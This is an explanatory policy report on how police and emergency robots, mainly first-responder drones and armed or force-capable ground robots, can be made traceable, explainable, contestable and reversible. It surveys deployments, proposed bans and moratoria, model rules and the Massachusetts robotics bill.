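# Accountability requirements for police and emergency robots: tracing, explaining and reversing autonomous physical actions

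## What police and emergency robots do, and what accountability demands of them

Police forces, fire departments and rescue services use robots to see, reach and occasionally act in places that are dangerous for people or slow to get to. Many are small camera drones, while others are tracked bomb-disposal machines, four-legged walkers such as Boston Dynamics's Spot, and wheeled robots that patrol stations and campuses. Accountability for such a machine means that after it acts, somebody can establish what it did and on whose authority, the people it affected can get a true account and challenge it, and a person or an institution answers for any harm. This was never simple with human officers, and it gets harder when the machine determines some of the details, such as when to launch, which route to take or where to film from.

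Lawyers do not agree on what a robot is. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari adopt the legal scholar Ryan Calo's broad definition of a robot as a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and then acts physically. This definition covers remotely piloted drones as well as robots that patrol on their own. It excludes much police software, such as facial recognition programs, because that software does not act physically.

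Isaacs and colleagues describe a spectrum of how much of a task robots carry out without a person. Under remote control, a person steers the robot throughout, as with most bomb-disposal robots. Under assisted control, the person still steers, but the robot might brake before an obstacle or close its own gripper around an object. Under supervised autonomy, the operator (the person who commands or supervises the robot) names a destination and the robot finds its own way there. The operator watches and can override the robot, meaning stop it, redirect it or take over. At the far end of the spectrum, the operator sets only a general goal, such as patrolling a site, and the robot carries it out with nobody supervising.

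A single robot can operate at several points on this scale in one afternoon, so it makes more sense to classify acts than machines. An autonomous action is a physical act whose timing, path or target the machine determines without a human command for that act.

### One drone mission, from call to landing

Drone as first responder (DFR) programmes illustrate this division of labour. An agency keeps drones at fixed stations and sends one to an emergency call, usually ahead of officers. Police in Chula Vista, California, started the first such programme in 2018, launching drones from the roof of their headquarters. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a brief from a technology-testing centre that works with the US Justice Department, divides a typical mission into triage, deployment, monitoring, return and documentation.

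A mission begins when an emergency call or a sensor alert appears on a screen in the drone centre. According to Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026), Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, told a 2026 conference that one link to 911 software saves a minute or two because the incident appears while the call is still in progress. In most programmes a person then decides whether to send a drone, weighing the weather, the kind of call, the distance and any competing calls. In Brookhaven, Georgia, the operator listens to the caller, runs through a mental checklist and asks a pilot on a rooftop to launch. Software can also make this decision; CJTTEC describes a product, Aerodome, that can assess whether a 911 call warrants a drone and launch the nearest one.

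Many departments have replaced the rooftop pilot with a docking box and a remote pilot. Sterling Heights, Michigan, can launch a drone from one of its three docks in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). The flight is often automatic. Staff using software from the manufacturer BRINC type an address or drop a pin on a map, and the drone flies there. Omaha's drones climb to 200 feet and travel to the scene by themselves, under a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air-safety regulator. Miami Beach police still fly most missions by hand because the city is compact and the pilots work closely with officers on the ground.

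Once the drone is over the scene, the operator studies the images and tells officers what they show. Miami Beach splits the work between a civilian who flies and a sworn officer who handles the radio. Some of the flying at this stage is also automatic. Skydio's Shadow feature follows a person or vehicle the operator selects. Bry rates its tracking as about equal to a novice or intermediate pilot's, and Skydio is training it to anticipate where a car will go so the drone can climb or shift before a building blocks the view. Because the drone sets its own path as it follows the target, each turn it makes is an autonomous action, even though a person supervises the mission.

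People still interpret the drone's pictures and decide whether officers should hurry, hold back or stay away. Brandon Karr, a former officer who started the drone programme in Pearland, Texas, says in the FAA's *Drone Debrief* that drones clear about a quarter of 911 calls there without officers attending.

When the call closes or the battery runs low, the drone flies back and docks, either on command or automatically. Bry said that when Skydio introduced its current dock, the drone was unable to land back inside on roughly one flight in 100, and that the rate is now about one in 1,000. At the current rate, a department making 10,000 flights a year would see about ten such failures. A drone that cannot dock may have to land somewhere else, which is an example of fallback behaviour, meaning what a robot does by itself when it loses its link, fails or gets no answer. After the flight, the software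 stores the video and the flight path, and staff enter the mission in the department's records.

### Can a sensor launch a drone by itself?

Several companies sell systems that link sensors to drones, and CJTTEC lists launch by an external sensor, typically a gunshot detector, as one of three ways to start a mission. Departments use the link more cautiously.

In Omaha, acoustic sensors pick up a bang, a computer locates it and a human reviewer confirms that it was gunfire, all within about 60 seconds. The alert then reaches the drone dashboard, and a pilot launches the drone. This account comes from *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder* by SoundThinking, which sells the detector, so the speeds deserve some caution, though a vendor has little reason to invent a human step. The process is much the same in Las Vegas, where the alert appears as a marker on the pilots' map, according to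 Saggiomo's *Drone as First Responder*, a set of slides from the city's police. Police in Pueblo, Colorado, require approval for each launch. SoundThinking's *How Pueblo PD Uses ShotSpotter and BRINC Drone Integration* gives practical reasons: wind, other missions in the area, and whether the alert is within range. Flock Safety, which sells both licence plate readers and drones, says that a plate match prepares the drone and a pilot then sends it with a click.

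Two cases come closer to a launch without a pilot's decision. Miami Beach is testing a system in which, when an officer asks for backup, the officer's body camera broadcasts its location and a drone takes off and flies there automatically. A human request therefore still starts the flight. In Montevideo, Uruguay, the Interior Ministry has connected the city's gunshot detectors to docked drones, and DroneDJ's *Hear a gunshot?* (2026) reports that an alert can dispatch the nearest one automatically. This is the closest case to a sensor launching a police drone without human approval, but the report relies on an announcement by the supplier, FlytBase, and "can" may not mean that the ministry routinely allows it. In the American departments described here, a person must still act before a drone launches.

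### How many agencies, and for what

The best count for the United States comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that obtained FAA records through a freedom-of-information request. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026) reported that over 1,000 public safety agencies had received the necessary waivers by February 2026, all of them after the FAA sped up its process in April 2025. The FAA had granted 976 waivers in the previous seven years, starting with the first DFR programme, a figure DroneXL (2026) also reports.

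The thousand are agencies and the 976 are waivers. The two shouldn't be added together, because an agency could hold several authorisations under the older system and many may have renewed under the new one. A waiver also doesn't prove that a programme exists. The same FAA process covers flights within the pilot's sight, and Lipton notes that some departments with permission have yet to start. CJTTEC, writing some time after the April 2025 change, estimated that 1,700 agencies used drones in some way but that only several dozen ran a DFR programme, and it called the exact number unknown. The figure of a thousand is therefore best read as a measure of intent.

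Police and fire departments have kept opening drone programmes. Los Angeles police turned a year-long pilot into a permanent unit on 13 August 2026, according to the LAPD's *Drone as First Responder* page. FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026) reports that Tucson's police and fire departments launched a joint programme in December, with drones expected on scene in two to three minutes. Drone use can also rise steeply within a single department. Las Vegas police recorded 729 drone missions in 2024 and 8,874 in 2025, by Saggiomo's figures, and now have 38 remotely flown drones at 12 docks.

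Much of this work is unrelated to crime. Drone pilots in Las Vegas share live video with fire commanders, who can switch to a thermal view to find hidden hotspots. FireRescue1's *CPSE report examines Drone as First Responder program adoption* (2026) describes fire departments that adjust their response after seeing live video. Some drones can carry a defibrillator or Narcan, which reverses opioid overdoses, and the network of drone docks in Asheville, North Carolina, supported search and rescue after Hurricane Helene. Isaacs and colleagues mention ground robots that enforced a pandemic curfew in Tunisia and looked for people smoking in prohibited places in Singapore.

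### What accountability asks for

*Principles for Responsible AI Innovation*, a guidance document from INTERPOL and the United Nations' crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), is the closest thing police have to a shared vocabulary on this subject. It addresses police agencies that build, buy or use AI of any kind, so its definitions need some adapting for robots.

INTERPOL and UNICRI say traceability includes recording each output together with the input data, the model and its settings, the user's name and the date. A robot's output is a movement, so traceability means being able to reconstruct from records what the robot did, on what inputs and on whose authority. If a drone followed the wrong car, the log would have to show who selected the car, what the camera recorded when the tracking went wrong, and whether anyone sent a command afterwards.

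Explainability is the ability to give a person a true and understandable account of why the robot acted. INTERPOL and UNICRI distinguish knowing how a system works internally from knowing why it produced a particular result. They accept that some models are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. Even for these models, a technique may identify the parts of an image that led to a result, which could be enough to show that a tracker was following a shadow.

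Contestability means that an affected person has a practical way to challenge an action and obtain a correction or remedy. INTERPOL and UNICRI treat the remedy as a separate principle, redress. This separation makes sense because a department can hear a complaint and still have no procedure for paying for a broken window. INTERPOL and UNICRI also include a narrower principle of accountability, which requires agencies to make clear which individuals are responsible for a decision made with AI.

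INTERPOL and UNICRI do not include reversibility on their list. Reversibility is the degree to which someone can stop an action midway, undo its physical effects, or cancel its legal consequences. The omission is understandable because most of their examples are software: a program that searches seized devices for evidence of child abuse, speech recognition for emergency calls, and face recognition in an airport. An officer can usually check the output before anyone acts on it. If a database wrongly lists a car as stolen, a clerk can correct the entry, and the error does not affect the driver unless police have already stopped the car.

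A robot leaves people much less time to intervene before it acts. Omaha's drones typically reach the scene within 90 seconds, and on the way they make small corrections, such as steering around a mast or a tree, too quickly for anyone to approve each one. INTERPOL and UNICRI distinguish a "human in the loop", who can intervene at every decision cycle, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system while it runs. They concede that keeping a human in the loop may be too burdensome in some settings, and automatic flight is plainly one of them.

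These robots also act around uninvolved people, who may never learn of it. EFF points to leaked San Francisco police footage in which drones watched innocent people for minutes without their knowledge, and people cannot contest an action they do not know about. A drone that falls into a street can also injure a passer-by, and correcting a file later will not undo the injury.

Deliberate injury by robots is rarer, and most robotic force so far has come from machines under remote control. In 2016, Dallas police used a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) describes a newer scheme at Deltona High School in Florida, where remote pilots can send drones with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel against an attacker. The autonomy that the public meets today is in launching, navigating and following. Still, one company sells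 a drone that follows a person by itself, and another flies drones that carry pepper gel. Combining the two does not look very difficult, which is why people are already debating the use of force by such machines before they have arrived.

There are four positions on how to keep police and emergency robots accountable. Some people would ban robots from using force at all, arguing that no record or remedy makes up for a wrongful death. Others accept the robots but want statutes that require a human to command any serious action and require agencies to report publicly on the robots' use. Defenders of existing law reply that the rules on police conduct, aviation and liability already apply to robots through the people who deploy them. A fourth group wants engineers to build logs, limits and ways of stopping the robot into the machine.

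## The case for banning robots that use force

People who want to ban armed police robots think accountability comes too late when a robot has injured or killed someone. Investigators can use a good log to establish who pressed the button, and a court can award damages, but neither restores a person's sight or life. Supporters of a ban think the only dependable safeguard is to keep all weapons off these robots, including less-lethal weapons such as tear gas, stun devices and impact projectiles, which are intended to incapacitate or repel people without killing them.

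Since 2021, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has campaigned to ban robots that use force. *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) calls for a law that would stop both drones and ground robots from doing any bodily harm, whether by ramming people or by using pepper spray, rubber bullets or stun guns. Under this proposal, cities would not buy armed machines.

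EFF argues that company policy does more than law to keep weapons off American police drones, and company policy can change. In 2021, Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* listed Skydio among the manufacturers with measures against weaponising their products. In June 2026, answering a podcast question about the military, Skydio's Adam Bry said it was "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to write such bans for their customers. He was not offering to arm the police, but his answer gives critics of police departments little reassurance.

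Human Rights Watch recommended a New York City bill of March 2021 as a model for other places. The bill would have barred police from using armed robots, or using any robot in a way substantially likely to cause death or serious injury. Human Rights Watch also wants a worldwide ban on fully autonomous weapons, in policing and border control as well as war, because it believes a machine that selects and attacks people without meaningful human control "crosses a moral line". Asaro (2016), in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, gives a more practical reason for the same conclusion: the rules on police use of force depend on judging whether someone has the ability and intent to do harm, and engineers would struggle to build that judgement into a machine.

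The moral objection to machines deciding to use force doesn't apply to the robots that American police have used for force, because a person has controlled each of them. Someone could accept that objection completely and still have no objection to a robot that fires when an officer presses a button. To justify banning that kind of robot, supporters need the other arguments, about distance, accidents and the spread of weapons.

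### A moratorium instead of a ban

*Police Robots*, a set of model rules from the Policing Project at New York University School of Law, proposes a moratorium that would be about as strict as EFF's ban while it lasted. It would forbid agencies from equipping a robot with a weapon for use against people, using any robot in a way reasonably likely to injure someone, or physically threatening anyone with a robot.

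The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants a permanent ban on armed robots. Max Isaacs, who directs the Policing Project's technology work, is more open to them. He told Governing, in *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*, that arming a robot might be appropriate in some scenarios but that "the evidence isn't there" yet.

The Policing Project argues that robots that use force are too risky for now because police oversight is weak and the law often shields officers from liability. It adds that researchers know too little about how these robots affect people and their rights. It suggests keeping the moratorium until a task force has surveyed the products on sale, set criteria for safety and accountability, and consulted the public, especially in the neighbourhoods where police would be most likely to send the robots. The task force would also propose changes to the law, including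 an end to immunity for reckless or negligent conduct that leads to injury.

A task force could finish its study in a year or two, but changing the law on police immunity is much harder. If legislators kept the moratorium until both were done, it could last about as long as a ban.

### What police have done so far

In 2016, Dallas police killed a sniper during a standoff by detonating explosives carried by a robot. He had killed five officers and injured nine other people. A grand jury later found his killing justified, according to Governing. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) calls it the first and only use of deadly force by robot in the United States.

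The Dallas case counts against the claim that robots blur responsibility, because an operator drove the machine, police chose to set off the bomb, and a grand jury reviewed what they did. Opponents of armed robots object to the precedent it set, which San Francisco nearly followed six years later.

A new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and seek public approval for using it. San Francisco's supervisors then voted 8 to 3 to allow robots armed with explosives in extreme situations where lives were at stake and no alternative was available (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*). EFF had called the plan "spectacularly dangerous" before the vote. After a public outcry, the supervisors reversed themselves and banned deadly force by robot. EFF now considers that ban too narrow because it doesn't cover less-lethal weapons.

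The less-lethal cases are not as well known but are probably a better guide to what police want from robots. In Lubbock, Texas, in 2024, officers used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect was barricaded. When he fled, the operators drove the robot onto him and pinned him down. In Los Angeles County in 2016, a robot with a claw took a suspect's gun. A ban on weapons alone would have stopped the gas in Lubbock but not the pinning, so stricter proposals also cover any use likely to injure.

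Police abroad have turned to drones to control crowds. Asaro notes that police in Lucknow, India, had acquired five drones designed to spray pepper on crowds, and that a South African company was marketing a drone with tear-gas pellet guns to mining companies facing strikes. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi. Gas spreads over everyone beneath it, including people who have done nothing, so most of the justifications for the Lubbock robot don't apply here.

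### How well the arguments hold up

Critics say an officer will use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in the same room. The Policing Project calls this dehumanisation, and others compare it to playing a video game. The argument is plausible, but it comes largely from the debate over military drones, and the analogy is loose. A drone crew in a war may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, but a police officer may not use force in this way. The Policing Project cites no study of police officers and asks for research on the subject. American police have killed only one person with a robot in a decade, but few police robots have carried weapons, so this does not prove that distance is harmless.

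Distance also removes one of the usual justifications for force. The law allows police to use force to protect themselves, but as Governing points out, "a robot doesn't have to fear for its life". If a man with a knife walks towards a robot, only equipment is at risk. However, police may also use force to protect other people, such as those endangered by a sniper or a school shooter. So this argument supports a stricter standard for robots, in which danger to the machine never justifies force, better than it supports a complete ban.

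Accidents are easier to document than hacking. In 2011 a San Francisco police robot dropped some old grenades and then ran over them, but none exploded. The Policing Project and Governing both mention hacking, but neither gives an example of an attacker taking over a police robot. Officers' guns also go off by mistake and hit bystanders, so the useful comparison would be between accident rates for robots and for officers, and neither source gives any.

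The argument that uses will expand has the most evidence, though much of it concerns surveillance. Before the San Francisco vote, EFF pointed to Predator drones, originally military aircraft, flying over protests, and to police flying a drone past the window of an activist's home. Asaro adds two examples involving weapons. Documents that EFF obtained in 2013 showed that US border officials had considered mounting less-lethal weapons on their Predators. In North Dakota, a 2015 bill would have banned arming police drones, but legislators amended it to allow less-lethal weapons, such as stun guns and tear gas, before passing it.

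Some evidence weighs against a ban. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that police departments often decline what manufacturers offer them, including specialised claymore mines for ending barricades. San Francisco's reversal also shows that the public can stop an expansion, at least when it hears about one in time.

### Pepper-gel drones in schools

American schools are now the main test of these arguments. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, was developing a drone armed with one to stop school shooters. Much of its ethics board resigned, fearing that the drones would stun innocent students or that hackers would take them over, and Axon halted the work.

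Another company, Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, has since gone further with a similar idea. It makes Campus Guardian Angel, the system at Deltona High School, which keeps small drones in boxes around the building. When a teacher raises the alarm with an app or a panic button, one of the company's pilots in Austin flies the drones at the attacker. The drones have sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and they can also break windows and ram a person at 50 or 60 miles per hour, depending on the account. The company aims to reach a shooter within 15 seconds.

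Reynolds (2026), in *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*, counted at least nine schools due to get the drones: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Florida's legislators put $557,000 into their state's pilot and Georgia's put about $500,000 into theirs, while the Colorado school is paying for its own.

Justin Marston, the company's founder, got the idea from the 2022 massacre in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 19 students and two teachers while police waited more than an hour to enter the classroom. Marston says most of the shooting in such attacks happens in the first 120 seconds. Few police officers can arrive that quickly, but a drone already in the building might.

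Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told Reynolds that a pilot making a split-second decision might go after a fleeing student, or mistake a police officer for the gunman, especially if a teacher had raised a false alarm. EFF adds that a shooter might fire at the drone and hit people running away behind it. It notes that the company's online demonstrations tend to show drones hitting stationary mannequins.

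By autumn 2026, the drones were in place in at least some schools. WBAP's *Austin Company Deploys School Safety Drones In Three States* (2026) reported on 7 August that, according to the company, the drones were already protecting schools in all three states. That may have been premature, because almost three weeks later *3 states are testing out drones* (Martin, 2026) still described schools there as planning to deploy them. Florida was further along. *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* (LaGrone, 2026) covered the start of term, and the drones at Deltona High School had been in place since the end of the previous school year. None of these reports, nor Roebuck's from mid-October, describes a drone confronting an attacker.

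The pilots are unlikely to show whether the drones work. Florida plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. But the Washington Post, whose tracker Reynolds cites, has recorded 435 school shootings since 1999, or about 16 a year. The United States has roughly 100,000 public schools, so at the average rate, a group of nine would have one shooting every several hundred years. Even if some of these schools face a much higher risk than average, the drones probably won't face a real test in one or two school years. Florida approved another $564,000 when the Deltona drones had not yet been used.

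The drones' uses may also expand. Marston told Reynolds that they wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight but could step in if a student pulled a knife. That line is defensible because a knife can kill, but it already allows uses beyond stopping a mass shooting.

A law that regulates only police departments might not apply to the people who operate the school drones, because a teacher starts the mission and a company's employee in another state uses the force.

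### The reply: a robot instead of a gun

In 2024 California's legislature passed AB 2681, which would have made it an offence for anyone, including the police, to make, modify, sell, transfer or operate a robotic device equipped with a weapon. POLICE Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom supported sensible restrictions but vetoed the bill. Newsom argued that police facing armed, barricaded suspects "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force", either to drive the suspects into the open or to protect officers. The magazine observes that this repeated the police lobby's argument almost word for word, which explains where the argument came from but doesn't show that it is wrong.

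If a man with a rifle has locked himself in a bedroom, officers may eventually have to go through the door, frightened and with their guns drawn, and there is a good chance that somebody gets shot. A robot lets them send in gas from a safe distance and give the man time to come out. The Policing Project, which opposes armed robots for now, accepts that such robots might let police use irritants instead of firearms and end some incidents without a death.

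This reply also addresses the main argument for a ban, that a wrongful injury by a robot is permanent. A wrongful shooting by an officer who had no robot to send is permanent too. If a ban prevents some wrongful robot injuries but causes some wrongful shootings, the permanence of the harm can't settle whether a ban is justified. That depends on whether robotic force mostly replaces gunfire or mostly adds force in situations where officers would otherwise have waited and talked.

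Nobody in this debate offers data on whether these robots prevent violence or lead police to use force sooner. In Lubbock, the gas may have prevented a shootout, or the robot may have allowed police to rush a siege that would have ended if they had waited. A useful study would compare many barricade incidents in departments with and without such robots, counting injuries, shootings and how often police used any force. The Policing Project wants this sort of research before it would lift its moratorium, and the need for it is a good reason to prefer a moratorium to a permanent ban. However, a strict moratorium would also prevent new American cases, so researchers would have to rely on past incidents and on other countries.

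Newsom's examples also support only part of his veto. They involve a remote operator and an armed suspect behind a door. They don't justify dropping gas on a march or letting software choose whom to spray. A legislature could forbid both and still permit remotely operated robots against armed, barricaded suspects.

### Bills in New York and Atlanta, and the UN talks

New York City's latest proposal is Introduction 871, the "Asimov Act", which Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced on 30 April 2026. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026), the bill would stop the New York Police Department (NYPD) from using or threatening to use armed robots, and from using any robot in a way substantially likely to cause physical injury. It is stricter than the 2021 bill that Human Rights Watch admired, which set the threshold at death or serious injury. In May 2026 the new bill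 was with the council's Committee on Public Safety.

The NYPD's robots are already banned from carrying weapons, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*, so the bill would change little immediately. But a department can rewrite its own policy more easily than a city can repeal a law, and Gutiérrez calls the bill "a proactive approach". Critics quoted in Fox 5 NY's *City Council bill would ban weaponized NYPD robot dogs* reply that police shouldn't give up effective technology while threats evolve.

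The bill's scope may be a bigger weakness. Hoodline's *City Council Rushes To Keep NYPD Robo Cops Unarmed* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report, says the bill explicitly excludes drones. If so, the bill fails EFF's test and would not cover the type of machine that schools are already equipping with pepper gel.

The Atlanta City Council debated a measure called the H.A.L.T. Act on 19 October. *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott* (Ritchie, 2026) describes the act as prohibiting armed robots. *'Robots with guns'* (Abusaid, 2026) describes it more narrowly, as barring police from acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight. Those narrower terms would not cover a robot with pepper gel, or a lethal robot controlled by an officer, as in Dallas.

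International talks are unlikely to fill these gaps. In November 2026 governments discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which concerns armed conflict. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, also treats the talks as being about warfare and policing as a separate problem for American lawmakers. An agreement under the convention would not by itself stop a city's police from arming a robot, especially one that an officer controls. Asaro notes that Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had argued that armed police robots would need their own new rules on the use of force.

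## The case for human command and public reporting set by statute

Most police robots carry no weapon, so banning armed ones would still leave a legislature with nearly all of the machines to regulate. One answer is to let police use robots on conditions: the legislature decides what the robots are for, a named person makes the decisions that affect people, and the agency records and publishes each use.

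Supporters want a statute because police departments have often decided these matters on their own. Isaacs and colleagues describe how New York's police acquired a Knightscope K5 patrol robot and a Boston Dynamics Spot without authorisation from the City Council. The department didn't need the council's money because it used proceeds from property that police had seized through civil asset forfeiture. EFF's Matthew Guariglia told Governing that most American departments have no policies on robots at all.

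Isaacs argues that the police should want rules too, since a bad enough incident with an unregulated robot could lead to a complete ban. San Francisco's reversal in 2022 gives his argument some support, because public anger caused it even without an incident.

### The Policing Project's ten provisions

Several groups have drafted model rules. In *Robocops to the Rescue?*, Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) list 25 topics for a model regulation. They are unusually hopeful that robots could reduce police misconduct by reducing face-to-face encounters. The Policing Project's *Accountability* is more useful here because it deals directly with who commands a robot. Its ten provisions belong to the same set of model rules as the moratorium on force.

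A legislature would start by listing the permitted uses. It might allow drones for emergencies but not for general surveillance, and police could not reuse emergency footage for a purpose not on the list. The law would also specify what data robots may collect, how long police may keep it, and which analytics they may run on it, such as facial recognition.

For each deployment, the agency would have to disclose how the robot served an authorised purpose, the type of incident, the data and analytics police used, and how the incident ended. For patrol robots, police would normally also have to announce in advance where the robot will patrol and why they chose that place, so that residents can see whether police send robots to some neighbourhoods and officers to others.

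The provision on human accountability matters most. People would decide where a robot goes and how it treats those it meets, and the system would log their commands automatically. Software could suggest sending a drone, but a person would have to be involved in the decision. Omaha's gunshot alerts would comply because a pilot launches each drone. Montevideo's would not if they really do dispatch drones without anyone's approval. Miami Beach's trial is harder to classify, because the officer who calls for backup doesn't choose to send a drone. Under a related provision, only a human could hold a conversation through a robot's loudspeaker, after giving their identity and agency.

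State attorneys general or inspectors general would routinely audit police agencies, and independent testers would check robots that work near people against minimum safety standards. Vendors would have to support their marketing claims with data. Isaacs and colleagues call unsubstantiated, for example, Knightscope's claim that its K5 robots cut crime reports by 46 percent in Huntington Park.

The Policing Project would also require vendors to be able to disable a robot, or take it back, when an agency breaks the law or the terms of service. This would work faster than a lawsuit, but few vendors will want to switch off equipment used by a police department that is a good customer. The provision does not specify who could order a vendor to act. An auditor or a court would be a better choice than the vendor itself. Finally, the law would need enforcement, through either a right to sue or an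 independent body that can compensate people.

### When the obstacle is a person

The human accountability provision makes an exception for some navigation decisions, such as those needed to avoid obstacles or hazards, which a robot may make by itself. This is sensible for trees and masts, but a person standing in a corridor is also an obstacle. The robot's path around that person is part of how it treats them, and the same provision leaves decisions about the treatment of people to a human.

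Suppose a patrol robot like the 400-pound K5 that New York tried in the Times Square subway station meets a man with a walking stick in a narrow passage. It can stop, back away or squeeze past. Nobody would want it to wait for permission before stopping, though even stopping could block the man's way out. There is a stronger case for requiring permission to squeeze past, because he might fall.

A separate rule in the Policing Project's *Force* forbids robots from touching people without consent or obstructing their movement, except in rescues or to keep people away from hazards. The rule covers only intentional acts, and it is hard to say that anybody intended the contact if navigation software chose the path. The ACLU of Florida has a simpler principle that robots may not use force of any kind, including "pushing, nudging, or pressing". It doesn't mention intent, so it would be easier to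 apply to a robot that brushed someone aside while steering itself.

A legislature could allow the robot to slow down, stop or move away from people by itself, but require a human command before it approaches them or passes close by. A supervisor would still need to notice when the robot had stopped in a doorway.

Skydio's Shadow feature, which follows someone after a single selection by the operator, goes well beyond avoiding obstacles. The provision doesn't make clear whether that selection counts as deciding where the robot goes. The Policing Project asks for "a reasonable degree of control" but concedes that courts have probably not yet had a chance to define it.

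### The Massachusetts bill, clause by clause

Massachusetts House bill H.5444 is the closest any state has come to a general law on armed robots, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*. The bill's full text is in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026).

The bill defines a robotic device as one that can move or fly and operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor, whether it follows commands, responds to sensors or does both. This covers remotely piloted and autonomous machines, and even a radio-controlled toy car. Isaacs and colleagues recommend narrow definitions, so that police need the legislature's permission for each new kind of robot. That makes sense for a law that authorises robots, but H.5444 is mainly a set of prohibitions, and a broad definition is better for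 those because it covers new machines automatically.

The bill's main prohibition would make it a crime for anyone to knowingly build, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot with a weapon, with at least 18 months in custody for a first offence. Weapons include chemical irritants, so the bill would apply to a private company's pepper-gel drones in a school. The attorney general could grant waivers for education or entertainment, but a drone meant to stop a gunman serves neither purpose.

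A second prohibition covers unarmed robots as well. Nobody, including a police officer, may knowingly use a robot to threaten to commit a crime, criminally harass someone, or physically restrain or try to restrain them. The police exceptions apply only to possessing or operating robots with weapons or "disrupter technology". The bill doesn't define that term, but it normally means the tools bomb squads use to break bombs apart. Because no exception covers restraint, Massachusetts officers who drove a robot onto a fleeing suspect, as police did in Lubbock, Texas, would be committing an offence under the bill.

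The word "knowingly" leaves a gap like the one in the Policing Project's rule on contact. If a robot autonomously pinned someone against a wall, and no person intended this or knew it would happen, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone had committed this offence.

Police could use armed robots for three purposes: handling explosives, destroying property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and related testing and training. Officers could use a robot to blow open a door and reach a hostage, but not to drive out a gunman with tear gas, or to kill him as police did in Dallas. The training exception seems to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to the uses in clauses (ii) and (iii), but (iii) is the training clause, so the drafters probably meant (i) and (ii). Read literally, the exception leaves out training for bomb disposal.

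Press summaries make the police exception sound much wider than it is. Young, in *Mass. House approves `weaponized' drone bill*, reports that police could still use weaponised robots for bomb disposal or "imminent threats". Winchester News' *Rep. Michael S. Day helps pass civil rights and technology bill* (2026), which comes from the office of the legislator who presented the bill, has much the same wording. Under the bill's text, an imminent threat justifies destroying property but not attacking the person who poses the threat.

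The same summary from Day's office says the warrant rule covers "any drones or other robotic devices" that enter private property, but the text applies it only to robots with a weapon or disrupter. Police would need a warrant to send such a robot onto private property, or to watch or track someone with it, whenever an officer would need a warrant to do the same thing. The surveillance part of the rule covers very little, because police could hardly ever lawfully use an armed robot for surveillance anyway. The rule doesn't cover the ordinary camera drones that police use to watch people, although the Constitution's limits on searches still apply.

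The bill also lets any individual sue over a violation for damages or a court order, and a plaintiff who wins recovers reasonable legal fees. Fee recovery matters when the damage is a bruise or a broken window, since few lawyers would take such a case for a share of the award. But someone injured when an unarmed police drone crashed could not sue under the bill, because a crash doesn't violate it.

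### What police would have to report

Every quarter, each police agency would report its uses of armed or disrupter-carrying robots to the state's public safety office, which would publish the information once a year. For each use, the agency would give five items:

- the date and time
- the scope, target and objective
- whether the robot had a weapon
- which permitted reason applied
- whether police obtained a warrant or other judicial authorisation

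Suppose police used a robot to blow open an apartment door during a hostage-taking. The public could learn when it happened, what the target was, that the robot was armed, that police cited an imminent threat and that they had no warrant. The public would not learn who gave the command to detonate, whether the robot positioned itself or an operator steered it, which software version it was running, or whether the blast hurt anyone behind the door. The Policing Project's provisions would fill two of these gaps because they cover the outcome of each deployment and the automatic logging of commands. They also omit the software version, which investigators would need to tell whether an update had caused a fault or fixed one.

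The largest omission is unarmed robots. A Massachusetts department could fly thousands of missions a year, as Las Vegas police do, with ordinary camera drones without having to report any of them.

Two earlier drafts of the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2024 and October 2025) required a report each time police used any robotic device, and applied the warrant rule to all such devices. The House Ways and Means Committee narrowed both requirements in the substitute it sent to the floor in May 2026. The number of drone flights may be the reason, but a simpler form for routine flights would have dealt with that. The bill would require the state's public safety secretary to write regulations, which could perhaps add questions to the reporting form, but extending the report to unarmed robots would probably take a new law.

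### Its supporters and its prospects

The ACLU of Massachusetts and Boston Dynamics backed the original bill, which state legislators Lindsay Sabadosa and Michael Moore introduced in 2023. Two trade bodies, MassRobotics and the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, also backed it. Wessling (2025) reports in *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* that Boston Dynamics and both trade bodies testified for the Senate version in July 2025.

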